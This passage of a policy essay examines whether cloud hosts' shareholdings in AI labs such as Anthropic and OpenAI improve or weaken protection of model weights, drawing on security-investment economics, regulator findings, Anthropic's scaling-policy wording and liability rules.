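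Their second family of curves is less encouraging about theft by governments. On those curves, information that is already very easy to steal is also very expensive to protect, and the best choice may be to spend nothing on it. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if an attack would otherwise succeed between roughly 10% and 70% of the time, and above 70% the firm does best to spend nothing more. A bigger loss widens the range, and by the same formula, doubling the loss extends it to about 4% to 87%.

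A stake gives the host more to lose if the weights are stolen, so it could persuade the host to defend against attackers it would otherwise not try to stop. But some attackers may not be worth resisting even with the largest plausible stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

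Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $1. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, where this assumption is unrealistic. It is reasonable for a host like Amazon, since a $14.7 billion loss is about half a percent of its market value. It doesn't suit the last row of the table, because a society facing a trillion-dollar harm would pay extra to avoid the risk. The $2.1 billion figure is therefore probably too low, even if every other number in the example is right.

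### A financial interest without a vote

Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares, but this limits their influence over security less than it might seem. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, separate a financial interest, which is a right to part of a company's profits, from control, which is power over its decisions. The two often come together, but they have different effects.

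A financial interest without control changes the decisions of the company that holds the shares. Suppose an airline buys 20% of a rival and gets no say in how the rival is run. If a passenger worth $100 in profit switches to the rival, the airline loses $100 and gets $20 back through its shares. It now has less reason to compete for that passenger, so it may raise its fares. The rival behaves as before, because the airline doesn't control it.

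Salop and O'Brien were concerned about the harm this does to competition, but the same logic supports the case for investing hosts. The decisions at issue concern the host's own buildings, staff and software, which it controls without a vote at the lab. Even non-voting shares give it the reason it needs to take more care.

The same arithmetic applies to the dispute between Hodak and Habryka. If an investing host with a 14.7% stake secretly used a lab's model to take $100 of profit from the lab, it would lose $14.70 on its shares. The stake makes theft slightly less attractive, but the host would still come out about $85 ahead. Fear of prosecution and disgrace is probably a far stronger deterrent.

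Control over the lab would add a second effect that could weaken security. Hunold and Schluetter, who apply this reasoning to suppliers and their customers, show that a shareholder with influence can lead a company it partly owns to pursue the shareholder's goals, as if the company owned part of the shareholder. A lab under such influence might count its host's security costs as its own and hesitate to ask for expensive protection. Nonvoting shares make this less likely, although a large supplier may have other ways to influence a lab.

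*The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019), a review of the evidence on investors who own shares in several competitors, says it is unsettled how much control ownership gives shareholders. The argument for investing hosts avoids much of that difficulty, since it depends on the shares losing value after a theft but not on the host having any power over the lab.

### What an owner might do that a supplier would not

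The formula treats security effort as an amount of money that the host can adjust gradually, but some of the most useful measures a host could take don't fit that description.

One way a host can help protect a lab's weights is to share what it knows about attackers. A large cloud company sees attacks on thousands of customers, and it may learn before the lab does that a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service is interested in the lab. A quick warning costs little money, but it can be awkward because the host may have to reveal something about another customer or admit a weakness in its own systems, and its lawyers may want time to review it. A host that owns part of the lab keeps part of the value that the warning saves. However, any host has some reason to warn a customer about an attack on the host's machines, so the stake probably makes the most difference in the awkward cases,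 such as when the host has a suspicion it can't yet prove or a flaw it would prefer to fix quietly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the gaps in weight security would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Some of that work would also inconvenience the host. The confidential computing that Gekker and colleagues recommend locks out the host's own administrators, which must make it harder for them to diagnose faults. A supplier with no stake in the lab might refuse to rebuild part of its data centres around one customer's needs. A part-owner has more reason to agree, because it keeps a share of the value that the work protects.

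A large one-off cost can outweigh the incentive that a modest stake creates, though. Gordon and Loeb assumed that extra security has no fixed costs, but noted that a firm would invest nothing if those costs were large enough. Suppose the host with a 14.7% stake already spends its $171 million, and a sealed facility costing another $500 million would cut the chance of theft from 1.8% to 0.8%. The reduction is worth $1 billion to the lab's owners together, but only $147 million to the host. The host would need to own half the lab for its share of the benefit to cover the facility's cost.

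That result depends on counting a single period, as Gordon and Loeb do, but a building lasts for years. If the same risk returned every year for ten years, the facility would save the host about $1.5 billion in expected losses before discounting, nearly three times its cost. An owner that expects to keep its shares for a decade therefore has good reason to build a facility that it would reject if it considered only next year's risk.

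A share's price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so a shareholder loses money at once if a theft lowers those expectations. A long compute commitment doesn't have the same effect, because a lab that can still pay owes the same amount after a theft. Weak security lowers the share price before a theft only if investors can see that it is weak, and they see even less of a data centre than the lab does. A host can also sell its stake. If Amazon sold its shares and notes once the restrictions on selling ended, it would still hold the weights in its data centres but would have no more interest in their safety than any other host.

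### Who inside the host decides

The calculation so far treats the host as one person who feels every loss and makes every decision. In a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft, the people who run data centres usually answer for costs, reliability and how quickly they add capacity. They don't earn bonuses when the company's investments rise in value. If stricter security checks caused a delay, it would appear in an Amazon data-centre manager's own results, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would appear in a part of the accounts she isn't responsible for.

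Economists call the cost of this kind of conflict an agency cost. Gordon and Loeb listed it as a limit of their work because they hadn't modelled what happens when senior management and the head of information security want different things. In the illustrative example, if the person who sets the security budget counted only half of the loss on the host's shares, the host with a 14.7% stake would spend $92 million instead of $171 million, and the chance of theft would be 2.6% instead of 1.8%. If she counted less than about a seventh of that loss, the stake would have no effect.

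Paying a cloud company's staff in its own shares gives them little extra reason to protect a lab's weights. If a theft cost Anthropic's owners $100 billion, Amazon would lose $14.7 billion, about half a percent of its market value. An employee who held $100,000 of Amazon stock would lose about $530, which is too little to make most people risk missing a deadline.

The best reply is that facility managers don't make the largest decisions. A chief executive and a finance director answer for the whole company, including its investments. They can approve a separate building for the lab's machines, keep its cost out of the cloud division's profit targets, or make a manager's bonus depend on passing a security audit. Habryka's worry about theft by a host assumes that senior executives could direct data-centre staff to bypass the usual controls. If so, they could also direct staff to tighten those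 controls. Microsoft's adjusted profit leaves OpenAI out, but the people who negotiated a stake worth over a hundred billion dollars are still unlikely to overlook it.

The reply is convincing for decisions that executives can see, such as what to build, which chips to buy and how many guards to hire, but weaker for daily care. A chief executive can order better vetting, but she can't watch each interview or tell whether the night shift investigates an alarm or switches it off. A lab also finds these tasks the hardest to check, and so the hardest to write into a contract. An investing host's executives could hire outsiders to attempt break-ins and bribes, and judge managers on the results. The stake gives them a reason to pay for such tests, which would let them measure part of the daily care they can't see.

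## The view that stakes weaken a lab's power to demand security

A host might also protect a lab's weights because the lab insists on it. Critics of the equity stakes can argue that taking a host's money weakens a lab's bargaining power, meaning its ability to get the terms it wants because the host would lose more from a refusal. They can also argue that the lab loses more through weak contract terms than it gains from the extra care a host takes as a shareholder.

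### How a customer gets costly terms

A lab might want outside auditors in its host's data centre, dedicated machines, stricter vetting of technicians, and a phone call within hours of any suspected intrusion. These demands burden the host. Auditors may find faults that it has to fix, dedicated machines stand idle when the lab doesn't need them, vetting slows hiring, and an early warning may be a false alarm. The host will agree if the lab pays enough, or if it believes the lab would otherwise move to another provider.

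The strength of a lab's threat to leave depends on its alternatives. A lab with an equally good offer from another cloud company can refuse to sign until its host accepts its terms, but one that needs machines next month and can't find them elsewhere will probably sign what it is given.

A cloud host that invests in a lab usually does more than supply it with machines. It may also design the chips that the lab's code runs on, sell the lab's models to its own customers, and compete with the lab using its own models. Each tie gives the lab something to lose in a dispute over security auditors. The host's sales staff could promote a rival model, or the host could give the next batch of chips to someone else. The lab's executives can foresee this without any threat from the host, so they may drop the demand for auditors from the next draft of the contract.

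Weak bargaining power doesn't always produce weak security. If auditors are worth $100 million to the lab and cost the host $60 million, both sides gain at any price in between. A strong lab pays close to $60 million and a weak one close to $100 million, but the lab gets the auditors either way. Critics of the stakes therefore have to explain why a weak lab would go without protection instead of paying more for it.

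A lab may not get the security it wants from its host, partly because it can't sensibly pay for care that it has no way of checking. A host may also refuse a lab's security demands at any realistic price, for instance because auditors would see other customers' systems. And negotiators have limited time and goodwill. If a lab is short of chips, they will probably use both to get chips sooner and leave security for the next contract.

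### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described its dependence on its hosts in a confidential draft of its prospectus. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025. Reuters calculated that the platforms kept roughly $351 million of the 2025 sales, or 16%, in fees. At the end of 2025, these partners were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

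The percentage seems to have stopped rising. The 44% reported for the first nine months of 2026 includes sales through Microsoft, so Amazon and Google together must have accounted for a smaller share than in 2025. But in dollars, sales through the cloud companies were already more than six times the total for 2025.

Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". It said the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this information could influence how much computing capacity they give it and how hard they try to sell its models. The bargaining argument describes a lab in this position, which fears losing capacity or sales if it annoys a host.

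In its coverage of the filing, Reuters described terms on pricing, billing and access to computing power but mentioned no security promises by the hosts. The prospectus may still contain some, since financial reporters had little reason to look for them. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about possible conflicts is weak evidence that any have occurred. In the filing, Anthropic also presented the partnerships as an advantage that let it reach customers faster than it could alone.

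The sales channel gives Anthropic some power too. If the fees stayed at 16 cents per dollar, the cloud companies earned about $2.3 billion from selling Anthropic's models in the first nine months of 2026. They would lose that income if Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic has direct contracts with the customers who buy through the cloud companies, so it could presumably keep some of them.

Clinton replied to Habryka that Anthropic made no exceptions for cloud environments, which implies that the company doesn't compromise on security. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the contracts.

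### What US investigators found in the agreements

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and related documents. FTC staff described the agreements in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report covers documents submitted up to September 2024, and the staff took no position on whether anyone broke the law. To protect trade secrets, they often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain clause without saying which partnership. Two commissioners dissented from part of the decision on the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

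The staff found that cloud companies more often had a right to be consulted than a right to decide. In at least one partnership, the host's executives could advise the lab's executives, and in at least one, the host received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent until it gave up the seat in 2024. The staff cautioned that the cloud companies had used such rights to very different degrees.

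A clause about product launches may matter more for security. At least one lab effectively had to keep the models on its host's cloud service as up to date as the ones it sold directly, so it couldn't release a new model on its own before launching it on the host's service. If the lab began to doubt that service's security, it couldn't keep its newest model's weights off the service until the host fixed the problem and sell the model elsewhere in the meantime, unless the contract made an exception. By agreeing to the clause, the lab gave up one of the few threats it could have carried out with little harm to itself.

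Hosts also learned a great deal about the labs' finances. At least one received customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and one wrote internally that its partnership showed it what infrastructure AI would need years ahead. A host that knows how much capacity a lab needs, and how soon, can tell whether the lab's threat to leave is real.

Some agreements also gave hosts access to the labs' technology. In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged employees, and one company called these embedded staff "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Since the hosts build competing models, a lab might well want to limit what their engineers can see, but it can't easily demand limits on access it has already sold. Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's weights, so OpenAI can hardly use confidential computing to stop Microsoft from holding a readable copy. It could still ask Microsoft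 to give fewer people access to that copy.

Leaving a cloud host was slow and expensive. Amazon and Google offered the AI chips they designed only through their own clouds, and a lab that switched chips had to rewrite the software that controlled them. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Chips were also scarce. In 2024 both Microsoft and Amazon told investors that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, so either could probably have rented any machines a lab gave up to other customers.

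One host wrote that if its lab ran out of money, it could resell the AI machines or use them itself and still recover what it had spent. A host that believes this has little to fear if its lab leaves.

These documents are now old. Public reports at the time put Anthropic's spending commitments at no less than $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, but it has now committed more than $100 billion to each. No host could easily find another customer for that much capacity. Google's planned sales of chip systems to Anthropic would also make access to its chips less dependent on its cloud.

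### What the UK regulator decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked how much influence each cloud company had over the lab it invested in. UK merger law recognises several levels of influence, including *material influence*, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, and *de facto control*, the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes. If the businesses are large enough in the UK, the CMA can review a partnership that creates either level of influence or raises it from the first to the second.

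In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA cleared the partnership because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the CMA had no basis for saying that the two companies supplied a quarter of any UK market. It didn't decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, so the clearance isn't evidence that Amazon lacked it. The CMA also explained that an agreement to supply computing power or distribute models can create material influence if the lab comes to depend on the other company.

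Two months later the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, and that its agreements to supply computing power and resell Anthropic's models were not exclusive. Google could consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Engadget's *The UK approves Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's investor relationships didn't reduce its "freedom to partner with others".

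Google's lack of votes is good evidence against the claim that it can give Anthropic orders. It is weaker evidence against the bargaining argument, because a supplier doesn't need votes to refuse a customer's request.

The Microsoft case is the clearest example. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA could act only if that influence had since grown into control. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but did not control OpenAI.

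The officials had read both companies' internal documents and considered Microsoft's investment separately from its supply of computing power. As an investor, Microsoft had few formal rights beyond the usual protections, but it had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. As OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, it had "a means to exert significant pressure". OpenAI had trouble selling its models as it wished and working with companies that used other clouds.

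OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft couldn't materially influence it. In September 2024 it identified five critical inputs that gave Microsoft potential leverage over it, and gave examples of Microsoft using that leverage. The CMA removed most of these examples from the published text. OpenAI wanted better terms from Microsoft at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But the CMA also found support for the later account in Microsoft's own documents.

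Microsoft's influence weakened as OpenAI found alternatives. OpenAI raised money from other investors in October 2024, and in January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI get some of its computing power elsewhere. The CMA cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing power as a particular reason for not finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. It had reasoned similarly about Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, according to *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. In that case, the CMA found that the agreements were too small to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft and therefore didn't give Microsoft influence.

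In these cases the CMA looked for dependence and treated the size of a shareholding mainly as a sign of it. The finding about Google may no longer describe Anthropic's position, because Anthropic's commitment to Google is now about 40 times the minimum reported at the time. The CMA also studied commercial policy, meaning what a lab sells, to whom and with which partners. Neither its decision on Microsoft nor the FTC staff's report gives an example of a host refusing a lab's request for better security. One can reasonably infer that a host able to block a lab's deals could also resist the lab's auditors, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

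### Several hosts and very large orders

If the problem is a lab's dependence on one cloud company, using several should help. OpenAI has been free to work with other cloud companies since April 2026. Anthropic buys capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, and rents two clusters of machines from SpaceX. Citing SpaceX's prospectus, capefearadvisors reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029 but can be canceled by either side.

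Anthropic can cancel its agreement with SpaceX, so it can tell SpaceX to fix a security problem or lose $15 billion a year. It cannot do this with most of its hosts, because the bulk of its cloud agreements are noncancellable, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If Anthropic moved work from Amazon to Google over a security dispute, it would pay for the same computing twice.

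Anthropic probably faces lower technical barriers to switching cloud providers than the FTC's staff feared for labs in general. It already runs models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it has done much of the work of adapting its software to each.

Spreading work across hosts also puts copies of the weights in more places. In the illustrative example, a host with a 14.7% stake had a 1.8% chance of theft. If three such hosts held the same weights and their risks were independent, the chance of a theft from at least one would be about 5.3%. More bargaining power might win the lab better security from every host, but each host would have to cut its risk by two-thirds, to about 0.6%, for the lab to be as safe as it was with one. A lab can avoid some of this added risk by keeping its most sensitive models with one host, at least until it sells them through all three clouds.

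The size of the labs' orders is a stronger reply to the critics. Few customers spend $110 billion with one supplier, and a cloud company would probably accept extensive audits to win such an order. But Anthropic's power over Amazon was greatest before it signed, while Amazon could still lose the order. Once the lab has promised to pay regardless of use, it can enforce the security terms in its contract but has much less to offer in exchange for new ones.

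Anthropic can still offer future orders. If it keeps growing, it will need more capacity than it has contracted for, and a host that wants the next contract has a reason to listen to complaints about the current one. This leverage works best for protections that a host can add during a contract, such as faster warnings or better vetting. It works less well for a separate building, which the lab would need to request before the host began construction.

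### What equity adds to dependence

Most of the pressures on a lab would exist even if its cloud host owned no shares in it. Chips would still be scarce and tied to particular software, cloud companies would still resell the lab's models, and contracts would still run for years. Judging the stakes themselves means asking what they change when everything else stays the same.

Shares alone make the host slightly easier to bargain with. Let *c* be what a protection costs the host, *v* what it is worth to all the lab's owners together, and *s* the host's stake. A host with no stake wants a payment of at least *c*. A host with shares also keeps a fraction *s* of whatever the lab gains after paying, so the lowest payment it will accept is

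*P* = (*c* − *sv*) / (1 − *s*)

The auditors cost the host $60 million and are worth $100 million to the lab. A host with a 14.7% stake in the lab would provide them for about $53 million. The stake saves the lab about $7 million, which helps but is hardly decisive.

A stake also makes it more expensive for the host to punish the lab. If Amazon held back chips during a dispute and the delay cost Anthropic's owners $1 billion, Amazon would bear about $147 million of the loss through its shares. This makes the critics' fear of retaliation against a demanding lab a little less plausible when the host is also an owner. An owner could still gain more from promoting its own rival model than it lost on its shares, but a host without shares would have an even stronger reason to retaliate this way.

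The critics have a stronger case about how the labs obtained the investments. One company claimed publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But internal documents seen by FTC staff suggest that several companies regarded the two as linked, and one host listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. The staff suggested that labs might have accepted longer commitments than they would have without the investment. If so, the investment weakened the lab by tying it to a longer contract, even though the host's shares now make it more accommodating.

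It is hard to tell how much of a contract's length is due to the investment. Anthropic has also signed contracts running to 2033 and 2034 with Nscale and Lambda, which have no publicly known stake in it. Long commitments are apparently normal for AI computing, perhaps because suppliers need them to finance their buildings. Rights to be consulted and regular reports on a lab's finances are more typical investor requests, so they are easier to attribute to equity.

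Money that a host has promised but not yet paid also gives it leverage over the lab. According to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm InterCapital, up to $20 billion of Amazon's planned investment and part of Google's depend on milestones. No security milestone appears in the published accounts. A lab waiting for such a payment might still prefer to avoid a dispute with its host. But Anthropic now has so much cash that losing $20 billion would hurt it much less than losing Amazon's first $4 billion would have in 2023.

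Equity probably gave hosts the most power in the labs' early years, when the labs were short of money and few others would pay for their computing. Terms that a lab accepted then because it was weak can stay in force after it grows stronger. Google's first letter setting out its special rights at Anthropic dates from October 2022, though the two companies had revised it by August 2024.

The most direct test of the argument would be to compare the security clauses in Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Nscale, but the contracts aren't public. Stricter terms in the Nscale contract would not settle the question, because Nscale is much smaller and needs Anthropic's business far more than Amazon does, which could also explain the difference.

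## The view that stakes obscure who answers for a theft

If a frontier model's weights were found on a foreign server, a court, a regulator and anyone harmed by the copy would want to know whose safeguards had failed. The host and the lab control different layers of a rented data centre and share control of accounts and keys, so either could have been careless. Critics can argue that a stake makes the answer harder to find, because an investing host has reasons to keep it unclear. The host loses money on its shares when bad news lowers the lab's value, wants its other customers to keep trusting its data centres, and may be sued.

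A host with a stake in the lab would benefit most from the explanation that a foreign intelligence service broke in by a method nobody could have stopped, and so would the lab. If the two had no financial tie, each might expose the other's mistakes to escape blame. As partners, they could agree on that explanation and settle privately who was at fault. This argument rests on incentives alone, since no public case shows a host and a lab doing this. They have had little occasion to, because no confirmed theft from a lab or its host is on record.

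### One theft, step by step

Suppose a technician at a cloud company that has invested in an AI lab uses her physical access to a server to copy the lab's decrypted weights from memory, then sells them.

The host has the best chance of noticing a theft because it keeps the door records, the camera footage and the log of who serviced which machine, while the lab mostly sees activity in its own accounts. In its published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists security measures it was planning in October 2024, including requiring employees to get approval before accessing the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Those measures could catch a thief who came in through Anthropic's own systems, but a technician reading a server's memory might never encounter them. Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had camera access or tamper-proof entry logs for every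 machine holding its weights. Even with them, he argued, Anthropic could hardly verify what the host said about where the machines were.

A colleague who suspected the technician could go directly to the lab. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a public form that outsiders can use to report security vulnerabilities, and a separate whistleblowing policy for Anthropic's own employees. A host employee who used the form would be reporting her employer to its customer, and would have to look outside that policy for protection against being fired.

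The host's contract probably obliges it to tell the lab about a theft, as cloud contracts usually do, but the duty normally begins only when the host becomes aware of it. A host that doesn't look closely at an odd log entry may never become aware of a breach. If the host does report a theft, the lab has to decide whether to tell regulators, investors and the public, and it can pass on only what the host has told it.

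Police can search the data centre with a warrant. Unless the lab's contract gives it a right to audit, the lab needs the host's permission to see the logs, or it has to sue. In an American lawsuit each side can demand the other's documents, and some of them become public at trial. But a lab that depends on the host for its computing has good reason not to sue, and outsiders would learn nothing new from a private settlement.

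### What the host would owe

Amazon's published customer agreement caps the company's liability at roughly what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. Google's and Microsoft's standard terms are similar. Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts, so their actual caps could be higher, lower or subject to exceptions for security failures.

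Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon, spread evenly over ten years, would put a standard cap at one year's spending, or about $11 billion. The theft in the earlier example cost the lab's owners $100 billion. The exclusion of lost profits may matter even more than the cap. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so nearly all of the lab's loss is future profit. Under standard terms, the lab might recover little beyond the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

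A stake changes these sums in two ways. First, the host recovers part of any damages it pays, because the payment raises the value of its stake in the lab. If it pays damages *D* and owns a fraction *s* of the lab, its net cost is (1 − *s*)*D*. With a 14.7% stake, damages of $11 billion would cost it about $9.4 billion, so it has slightly less reason to fight the claim. Second, the host loses $14.7 billion on its shares, which is more than the cap.

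That second figure is the best answer to the critics on who pays. Where a contract excludes lost profits, the shares may be the only way a host bears much of the lab's loss. But the host loses the same $14.7 billion whether its own technician or a lab researcher leaked the weights, so its loss from the stake doesn't depend on whether it was responsible for the theft.

It also does not help people outside both companies. A contract's liability cap binds only the companies that signed it, so someone harmed by a stolen model could in principle sue either company for more than the cap. But she would have to prove which company had been careless, using records that the companies hold. She would then have to persuade a court that the carelessness caused her injury, even though a thief and perhaps a later criminal also played a part.

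### When a stake rewards silence

The host's reasons for staying quiet can be put in the same terms. Let *F* be the amount by which the lab's total value falls if the theft becomes public. A host with no stake that discloses a theft pays damages *D* and suffers some harm to its reputation. An investing host suffers the same harm to its reputation, pays a net (1 − *s*)*D* and loses *sF* on its shares. The stake therefore adds

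*s*(*F* − *D*)

to the cost of disclosure. If publicity would cut the lab's value by $50 billion and the host would owe $11 billion, a host with 14.7% has about $5.7 billion more to lose from disclosure than a host with no shares. Liability caps make this worse, because they keep *D* small while *F* can be very large. (The $50 billion is invented, like the $100 billion.)

The calculation holds only if the theft stays secret. If it comes out anyway, the share price just falls later, and the host also has to explain the delay. Any host, with or without a stake, also has some reason to hide a breach. If its whole business depends on customers' trust, the harm to its reputation could easily exceed $5.7 billion.

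The formula also doesn't distinguish between telling the public and telling the lab. A private warning protects some of the lab's value, which an investing host shares, so a stake should make a host quicker to tell the lab and slower to tell anyone else. Critics therefore have a weaker case when they worry about the lab's shareholders than when they worry about people exposed to a stolen model, who need the warning but own no shares.

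### The dispute over host employees

The lab's security policy may help settle who is responsible for a host's staff. A November 2025 post by Habryka set off a long argument about this. He claimed that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against theft by, among others, its own hosts, and that it was probably breaking the promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy then in force, set out a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard applied, for example, to a model able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological weapons. Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal such a model's weights. The policy listed organised criminals, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and internal employees among these attackers. It excluded states that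 specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups that had state-level resources and could invent new methods of attack.

In a footnote, Anthropic limited its promise about insiders to those with no access to "systems that process model weights". The promise did not cover a "sophisticated insider", meaning one who had such access or could request it.

Habryka reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each field a corporate espionage team. Anthropic's model, Claude, was sold in many of their cloud regions, so he presumed that its weights were in many ordinary data centres, within reach of such teams. He inferred weak protection from an Anthropic paper recommending measures that most data centres hadn't adopted, but he had not seen any host's actual controls.

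Anthropic gave Habryka two answers that are hard to reconcile. Clinton said that Anthropic made no exceptions for cloud environments, which implies that the promise covered the hosts. But a second Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden (presumably Holden Karnofsky), replied that theft ordered by a host's executive was out of scope, because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders. He described this as separate from Clinton's point. Clinton then told Habryka briefly that the same update dealt with his concerns.

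The central question was whether a host's employee is an "insider". Karnofsky thought so, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He argued that people with authorised access pose the same kind of problem whoever employs them. Habryka replied that everybody he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers would expect 50 to 100. He said that reading would also let Anthropic hand unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking its policy.

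Habryka has the better case on the text. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". In explaining the May update, Anthropic referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which is an odd way to describe the staff of three cloud companies. Its lower security standard, ASL-2, lists insider risk under workforce and hosts under suppliers. A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would be strange if the standard ignored the partner's staff. The main counterargument is that the footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access and never mentions who employs them.

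Karnofsky then gave up part of his position. He said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems. On that reading, the promise does cover the technician in the hypothetical theft, since nobody authorised her to see the weights. Later in the thread he added that his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but that he didn't know the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. He guessed that they would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, while Habryka guessed that many of them could do it without too much trouble, and neither could show the other any evidence.

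Two people who knew the policy well needed several rounds to work out whether it covered a host's technician. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that responsibility is unclear. It is much weaker evidence that stakes obscure it, because the policy's wording would be just as unclear if Anthropic's weights were in a data centre whose owner held no shares in the company.

The timing was also awkward for Anthropic, which narrowed the promise in the same month that it first applied the standard, to its Claude Opus 4 model (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its stated reason was that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for getting round the safeguards was more likely than theft to cause this. That is a sensible reason to worry less about insiders, but it does not address whether a rival that hosts the model might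 copy it for commercial use.

### Hosts under version 3 of the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, left the argument about insiders unsettled. It names no cloud host and drops the earlier clause about partners' environments. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the policy replaces the list of attackers with a more general aim. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing weights. If a host copied Claude to improve its own products, it would harm Anthropic, but the copying wouldn't obviously undermine that argument.

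For much more capable models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Google and Microsoft develop models as well as hosting them, so under such a regime Anthropic could stop defending its weights against them. Anthropic also recommends controls on employees and contractors with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive, but doesn't specify whether a host's technicians count as contractors. It presents these measures as advice to the industry, which it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the wording on these points.

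Version 3 adds a requirement that Anthropic describe its safeguards in a public risk report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists controls against weight theft among the protections for its stronger models. But the policy allows Anthropic to redact sensitive details, and its examples of such details include the organisations Anthropic works with. Facts about a host's security are therefore among the most likely to be missing from the public version.

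The policy requires an outside review when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, and the reviewers then see a fuller text. Anthropic says that, under a change made in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. A reviewing organisation may not have any financial interest in Anthropic, which rules out Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic evidently agrees with the critics that owning its shares could make somebody less candid about its risks, but it has no such rule for the companies whose account of a theft it would have to rely on.

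### Whose duty the law makes it

A voluntary policy can be rewritten, as this one was. The laws on frontier models are firmer, and they require the company that develops a model to protect its weights.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | What a stake changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models, with the main duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish how they secure unreleased weights; report certain thefts | Nothing, unless the investor controls the developer; then its revenue counts towards the threshold |
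| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | A minority stake doesn't move the duty to the investor |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | The model's provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure; under the code, report a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days | A minority stake doesn't move the duty to the investor |

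Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build models, so these rules can apply to them, but only for their own models. A host's 14.7% stake in Anthropic doesn't make it answerable for how Anthropic protects Claude. The critics are wrong on this point, because regulators know to call the lab after a theft, whoever owns it.

The California law also avoids the dispute over whether a host's technician is an insider. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties", which covers the technician either way. The law's reporting duty is much narrower. Its category for weight theft covers only thefts that result in death or injury, so a lab might have nothing to report if a foreign intelligence service took a copy and used it quietly.

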